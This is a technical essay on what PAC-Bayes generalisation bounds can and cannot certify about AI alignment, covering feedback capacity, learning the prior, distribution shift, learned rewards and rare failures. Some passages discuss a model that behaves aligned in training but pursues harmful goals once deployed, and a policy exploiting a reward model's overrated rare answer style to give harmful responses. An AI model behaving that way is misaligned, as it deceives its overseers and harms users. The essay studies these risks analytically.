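A preference model can reflect people's values only as far as their feedback reveals them. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) treats feedback as a channel with limited capacity. A person's values U influence an internal judgement, which influences the feedback. The capacity C is an upper limit on the average information about U that one piece of feedback carries, given the context.

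For a learner trained on m pieces of feedback, Cao derives

E[KL(Q‖P)] ≤ m·C + m·I(U;context) + ρ + KL(P*‖P)

P* is the oracle prior, I(U;context) is the information that the context alone gives about the values, and ρ bounds what the learner picks up from the sample beyond the values. The inequality follows from the identity for the oracle prior by replacing the mutual information between policy and sample with an upper bound.

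Cao remarks that limited feedback restricts how informative a prior can be and that this restriction enters through the KL term, but the inequality does not establish this. The capacity limits how much the learner takes from its training sample, so a lower capacity makes the right-hand side smaller. The quality of the prior appears in KL(P*‖P), which the capacity does not limit.

The term m·C also grows in proportion to the data. A yes-or-no answer can carry up to ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, so for 1,000 answers the term can reach 693. That equals the divergence of the learner that memorised the safe side of 1,000 fields, and it gives a margin of 59 points. The capacity alone therefore does not guarantee a useful bound.

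A short argument supports Cao's remark in a simple case. Suppose the target policy is a random draw from the base prior, and the engineer builds a new prior from feedback about it. The average increase in the target's log-probability cannot exceed the information that the feedback carries about the target. Raising the target's probability from 10⁻⁵ to 0.2 increases its log-probability by 9.9 nats, or 14.3 bits, which takes at least 15 error-free yes-or-no answers. If each answer is wrong at random 25% of the time, it takes at least 76.

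Developers can therefore tolerate random errors, because they can collect far more comparisons than this. Systematic errors are a bigger obstacle. If people would give the same feedback about a correct policy and a persuasive but wrong one, developers cannot use that feedback to tell the two apart, however many comparisons they collect.

Cao also proves a minimum error rate that does not depend on the amount of training data. If M values are equally likely and each requires a different action, the error rate is at least 1 − (C + ln 2)/ln M. For 16 values and one yes-or-no answer, this is 50%. However, the proof assumes that the policy must infer the values in each new case from one piece of feedback. If the values stay the same from case to case, feedback accumulates, and four well-chosen yes-or-no questions with correct answers can identify one of 16 values. Cao does not measure the capacity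 of any real feedback process, so the minimum in practice is unclear.

### Learning the prior that people would use

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a more ambitious use of human judgement, called "learning the prior" or imitative generalisation. A neural network may generalise differently from a person who had studied the same data, so Christiano suggests using people's judgements of plausibility to choose between explanations that fit the data equally well.

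In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes explains the idea with photographs of dogs. All the huskies in the labelled photographs stand on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs stand on grass. A network might learn that white pixels in the lower half of a photograph indicate a husky. People would find it more plausible that "husky" refers to a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

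The proposal is to search for a text z, such as a set of instructions for recognising breeds, that maximises

ln Prior(z) + Σ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

where xᵢ is a labelled photograph and yᵢ its label. People judge how plausible z is and how likely each label would be if z were true. They cannot do this for every text and photograph, so networks learn to imitate their judgements. People then use the best z to label a sample of the new photographs, and another network learns to imitate those labels. No network has to generalise from snow to grass by itself.

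The quantity −ln Prior(z) is the same penalty as ln(1/P(π)) in the bound for listed policies. Barnes suggests asking people which of two texts is more plausible and training a model on their choices, which amounts to a preference model over explanations. Such comparisons are enough to find the best text, but they give only ratios of probabilities. A PAC-Bayes bound needs probabilities that sum to at most one over all texts, so the engineer would have to estimate a normalising constant like E_P₀[exp(β·J)].

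The scoring procedure would miss the main benefit of the human prior in this example. If the certification photographs show huskies only on snow, the rule about white pixels counts as good, and a prior that favours it can score as well as one that favours the rule about wolf-like dogs. The score would distinguish the two priors only if the sample included huskies on grass.

The proposal faces serious practical problems because searching over long texts is difficult and some knowledge may be hard to put into words. The review *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that people may need only a small part of a long text to label one photograph, but must evaluate the whole text to judge its prior probability. One alternative is to let z be a neural network with notes on what its parts do. People would then have to check that the notes are true, for example that a part labelled "husky detector" responds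 to huskies rather than to snow.

Barnes described imitative generalisation as more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and later said that no version then under consideration seemed likely to work. Christiano first imagined z as a body of text, much larger than a neural network, that another model would summarise for people. About a year later, he thought z would instead have to reflect the structure of the original network.

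## What a small bound does not guarantee

Even with an ideal prior, a PAC-Bayes bound limits only the average loss of policies drawn from the posterior, on cases from the distribution that supplied the certification sample. A certified policy can still do badly if conditions change, if the loss measures the wrong thing, if rare failures are severe, or if the engineer deploys one fixed policy instead of drawing from the posterior.

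### Changed conditions

Suppose a vehicle collides in every foggy field and nowhere else. If 1% of fields are foggy, its risk is 1%. Moving it to a coast where 30% of fields are foggy raises its risk to 30%, however well the prior fitted. The certificate is still correct, but only for the original fields. Differences between a simulator and reality have the same effect, which may be why some of Ren and colleagues' real-robot trials fell below the certified success rate.

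Fog is an example of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right response to each input does not. Under label shift, the mix of right answers changes, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same. Under concept shift, the right response to an input changes. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the most common mistake is to name the kind of shift without checking that the supposedly stable part is stable.

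Unlabelled cases from the new distribution help only partly. For yes-or-no tasks, Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, draw two policies at a time from the posterior and split the risk into two parts:

R(Q) = d/2 + e

Here d is the probability that the two policies disagree, and e is the probability that both are wrong. It follows that

R_new(Q) ≤ R_old(Q) + ½·|d_new − d_old| + |e_new − e_old|

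The engineer can measure disagreement without labels, but needs labels from the new distribution to measure the last term. If every policy in the posterior makes the same mistake in fog, they never disagree about it, so the first two terms stay small while the risk rises. In practice, Germain and colleagues assume that the last term is small and neglect it. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) proves that without some assumption about the new labels, more data cannot always make the excess error arbitrarily small, even for linear functions.

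If only the distribution of inputs has changed, the engineer can give more weight to the sampled cases that have become more common. These weights are usually estimates, so *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) adds a term for their error, the ratio bias, to the generalisation gap.

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the downside of such repairs. They studied systems that answer only when they are confident enough, and certified that at least 90% of the answers given were correct. The certificates use classical binomial bounds instead of PAC-Bayes, but rest on the same assumption about the distribution. When 30% of the requests were of a kind the system could not handle, the share of correct answers fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact ratios raised it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5%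 of requests.

Reweighting cannot help when the right answers change but the inputs look the same. At a shift severity of 5%, recalibrating with fresh labels brought the share of correct answers back to 91.3% but roughly halved the number of requests answered. At 10%, the recalibrated system answered no requests. Monitoring was also slow to detect these shifts. With 2,000 checks, it detected a 2.5% shift only 11.3% of the time.

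A policy can also keep working after its guarantee no longer applies. *PAC Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that saves computation on mathematics problems unless the model is too uncertain. The researchers set the uncertainty threshold on 300 problems, then tested the method on sets in which up to 30% of the problems were harder competition problems. The error stayed below its target because the model was more uncertain on the harder problems, so the method saved less computation on them. No theorem ensures that a model will be more uncertain on harder problems.

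A labelled sample from the new distribution restores a guarantee. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for a language model chosen without looking at m new prompts, with k answers to each, the accuracy on the new distribution is at least the measured accuracy minus

(1 + 1/√k)·√( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

With 4,096 prompts, 64 answers to each and δ = 0.05, this margin is 2.4 points, compared with 10.9 for the mathematics certificate. The formula has no term for the length of the model's file because the new prompts were not used to choose the model. The evaluation is therefore an ordinary held-out test, and the prior no longer matters. If the engineer also wants to adapt the policy to the new prompts, they can use the old posterior as the prior, and the KL divergence then measures only the adaptation.

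Zhu and colleagues tested each of their four specialised models on the other three domains. In nine of the twelve combinations, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the base model's accuracy. The model trained on mathematics gained 25.9 points on general knowledge, while the one trained on database queries lost 4 points on mathematics. No one could have predicted either result from the certificates for the original domains.

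### Two policies with the same record

Suppose every obstacle in the 1,000 sampled fields is a red barrel. One policy steers around anything solid, and another steers around anything red. Neither collides in the sample, so their empirical risks are equal, and the Gibbs posterior keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the prior. Sampling more fields with only red barrels would not change that ratio.

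The table compares two priors. For each, the posterior is the prior restricted to these two policies. The certificate uses Maurer's bound with δ = 0.05. In the new fields the obstacles are grey, and the policy that avoids red things hits an obstacle every time.

| | Prior favours "solid" | Prior favours "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of "solid" | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Prior probability of "red" | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ |
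| KL divergence | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Certified collision rate, old fields | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Collision rate, new fields | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The prior determines which policy the learner returns, but the two certificates are identical. The engineer needs either fields with other obstacles or a reason, independent of the sample, to think "solid" is the right rule.

*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that infinitely many functions fit the training data but differ on other inputs, and that a model's inductive biases determine which one it learns. In the agenda's worst case, a model behaves just like an aligned one during training and pursues harmful goals once deployed. A PAC-Bayes bound cannot rule this out if the model can distinguish training from deployment.

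### A learned reward and the intended goal

A certificate applies to the loss the engineer computed. If that loss comes from a preference model's scores, a small gap means new answers will score about as well as the sampled ones, but people may still dislike the new answers. A preference-weighted prior can tighten such a certificate while making policies that the preference model overrates more probable.

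The bound by Tang and colleagues shows how little the prior can do about this. The prior affects only the sampling error, which for n prompts and K answers to each is

(1 + 2bt)·( √(D/2n) + √(D/2nK) ), with D = KL(Q‖P) + ln(8/δ)

The bound adds the preference model's error term, A·√L, which Tang and colleagues call the reward shift error. It also adds a clipping error, which is b times the average amount that clipping removes from the log-ratio.

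Take a KL penalty of weight b = 0.05, a clipping threshold of t = 10, K = 8 and δ = 0.05. Suppose the preference model's typical error √L is 0.1, and A = 3 because the tuned policy's answers have moved away from the preference model's training data. Suppose also that clipping removes 4 from the log-ratio for 1% of answers. The errors, in hundredths of the reward scale, are:

| | 10,000 prompts, KL = 10 | 10,000 prompts, KL = 0 | 100,000 prompts, KL = 10 |
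|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 7.4 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Reward shift | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Clipping | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 37.6 | 34.5 | 32.6 |

A perfect prior removes about 3 points, and using ten times as many prompts removes about 5, but neither changes the 30 points from reward shift. Tang and colleagues bound A by the product of two factors, one for changed prompts and one for changed answers. Collecting human comparisons on the tuned policy's answers can reduce the second factor. Their bound does not apply if the policy gives answers that could never have occurred in the preference model's training data.

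Training a policy to maximise a learned reward makes such a shift likely, since it steers the policy towards answers that the preference model overrates. Lukas, summarising a co-written 2025 paper in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, calls the result error-regret mismatch. The reward model has a low average error on its training distribution, but the policy that maximises it has high regret, meaning its true reward is far below the best achievable.

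The example in the summary is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. It could give a harmful answer in many styles, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji, and some will be very rare in the training data. Suppose one style makes up 1 in 10,000 training answers, and the reward model scores it 1 instead of 0. This adds only 0.0001 to the average error, but a policy that maximises the learned reward may use that style every time.

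The paper calls a training distribution safe if every reward model within a permitted error leads to a policy with regret below a given limit. Any distribution that covers every possible answer is safe if the permitted error is small enough. But the required error shrinks with the probability of the rarest answer, so it is usually far too small to reach. For a fixed permitted error, a distribution is unsafe if some bad policy relies on answers that are rare enough under it. Sometimes no distribution is safe. For example, with 1,000 harmful styles that do not overlap, at least one must make up 0.1% or less of the training data, and a bad policy could rely on that style.

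The KL penalty in RLHF does not remove the problem. Suppose a harmful style has a probability of 0.1% under the reference model, and the reward model scores it 1 and all other answers 0.5. With b = 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the harmful style by e¹⁰ (about 22,000), raising its probability to 96%. If its initial probability were one in a million, it would reach only 2%, so the penalty gives some protection when scores are capped. Without a cap, a higher score can make up for a lower probability. The paper proves that RLHF is unsafe in this sense whenever each prompt has a bad answer that is improbable enough under the reference model.

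These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model can fit the data, but not that training is likely to find it. Lukas expects deep learning to do better than the worst case. Still, the results limit the use of a PAC-Bayes bound on the preference model itself, because such a bound can establish a low average error, but that alone does not imply low regret.

### Rare failures inside a small average

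Suppose an assistant has a certified failure rate of at most 1%. It makes a minor mistake that costs $1 on 0.9% of prompts, and a disastrous one that costs $10 million on 1 prompt in 100,000. The total failure rate is 0.901%, so the certificate is correct. On average, the minor mistakes cost about one cent per prompt and the disasters cost $100. With a million prompts a day, there would be about ten disasters a day, yet a sample of 1,000 prompts would have a 99% chance of containing none.

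Putting the costs into the loss does not help much. The theorem requires losses between 0 and 1, so the engineer would have to divide all costs by $10 million. With 1,000 prompts and a KL divergence of zero, the margin of 6 percentage points then corresponds to $600,000 per prompt.

The engineer could instead certify only the rate of disasters. Showing with 95% confidence that this rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 prompts without a disaster for a policy fixed in advance, and about 1.7 million for a learned policy with a prior probability of 10⁻⁶. A better prior reduces the second number, but not below the first.

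An average can also hide a group of users for whom the policy always fails, if they send less than 1% of the prompts. A certificate for each group would reveal this, but would require more data. Priye and colleagues consider certifying that a system's error rate is at most 10% when its true rate is 5%. An 80% chance of obtaining the certificate requires 179 labelled answers for one group, but 450 per group for fifty groups. If the true error rate is 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407.

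The same issue came up in discussion of Christiano's "learning the prior". Because people label a random sample of the new cases, the model cannot distinguish training from deployment. One objection was that a model trained on N answers and deployed on 10N more could still give catastrophic answers at random, with probability 1/(10N) each time. It would have about a 90% chance of giving none in training and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in deployment.

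Christiano agreed that the method bounds only average quality and that developers need something else, such as a form of adversarial training, for failures too rare to appear in training. Adversarial training searches for inputs that make the model fail. He thought the proposal comes first, because adversarial training is of little use if nobody can tell whether a given behaviour is good. Another participant added that sampling from the deployment distribution ensures the right behaviour in the limit of infinite data, but that with finite data a deceptive model can still sometimes misbehave.

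AISI lists a related open question, which is whether a PAC-Bayes or compression argument can bound the remaining probability of a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) when the model checks its own output. It says it knows of no earlier work on this. An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound would cover attacks drawn from a fixed distribution, but real attackers look for whatever works. Even an attacker who doesn't adapt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts, if each has a 0.1% chance of success.

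### One policy or a distribution over policies

A low average risk under the posterior limits how much probability the posterior can put on bad policies. If the average is 5%, at most a tenth of the probability can lie on policies with a risk of 50% or more. Drawing a new policy for every case is often unacceptable. A patient, for example, should not get a different diagnosis each time the same scan is processed. The engineer may therefore deploy a single policy, which could still be one of the bad ones.

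A policy with the posterior's average weights can perform worse than one drawn from the posterior. Suppose a single weight controls how a vehicle passes an obstacle straight ahead, where −1 means left, +1 means right, and 0 means straight on. If the posterior is an even mixture of −1 and +1, its average risk is zero, but the policy with the average weight, 0, hits every obstacle.

Researchers call bounds for a single draw, like the one in Alquier's tutorial, "disintegrated". A general version, which *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* attributes to Rivasplata and colleagues, also gives a square-root form. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw,

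R(π) − r(π) ≤ √( (ln(Q(π)/P(π)) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

For the three policies in the first section's example, with 1,000 fields and δ = 0.05, the margin is 5.2 points if the engineer draws A, 5.5 for B and 6.8 for C, compared with 6.5 for the posterior average. Certifying a single draw therefore adds at most 0.3 points to the margin here, but the guarantee is narrower. It covers only the posterior that a fixed learning algorithm returns, rather than all posteriors at once, and it applies only to a policy drawn at random, so the engineer can't choose which one to certify. An engineer who draws ten policies and keeps the best has to replace δ with δ/10.

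The log-ratio is awkward to minimise during training because it depends on the draw. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) replaces it with the Rényi divergence, which depends on the whole posterior. At order 2, this divergence is ln Σ Q(π)²/P(π). In the example it is 1.86, compared with a KL divergence of 1.375, and the resulting margin is 9.2 points for whichever policy the engineer draws.

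The bound for listed policies does not have this problem because it covers each policy separately. Zhu and colleagues' original certificates therefore apply directly to the one model they would deploy.

For classifiers, another option is to let all the policies in the posterior vote. When the vote is wrong, at least half of the posterior's weight is on policies that are wrong, so the vote's risk is at most 2R(Q). A certificate of 16.5% for R(Q) therefore becomes 33% for the vote, although voting usually lowers the actual error.

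Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, start from an exact relation for any single policy π:

R(π) = (R(Q) − u) / (w − u)

Here u is the posterior's average error on cases that π gets right, and w is its average error on cases that π gets wrong. For a vote, the worst case is u = 0 and w = ½, which gives the factor of two. If u were 5% and w were 80%, a posterior risk of 16.5% would mean the vote's risk was only 15.3%. The engineer does not know u and w, but can compute lower limits on them from the voting weights. Leblanc and Germain's bounds were up to twice as tight as common alternatives, but the resulting vote was sometimes less accurate.
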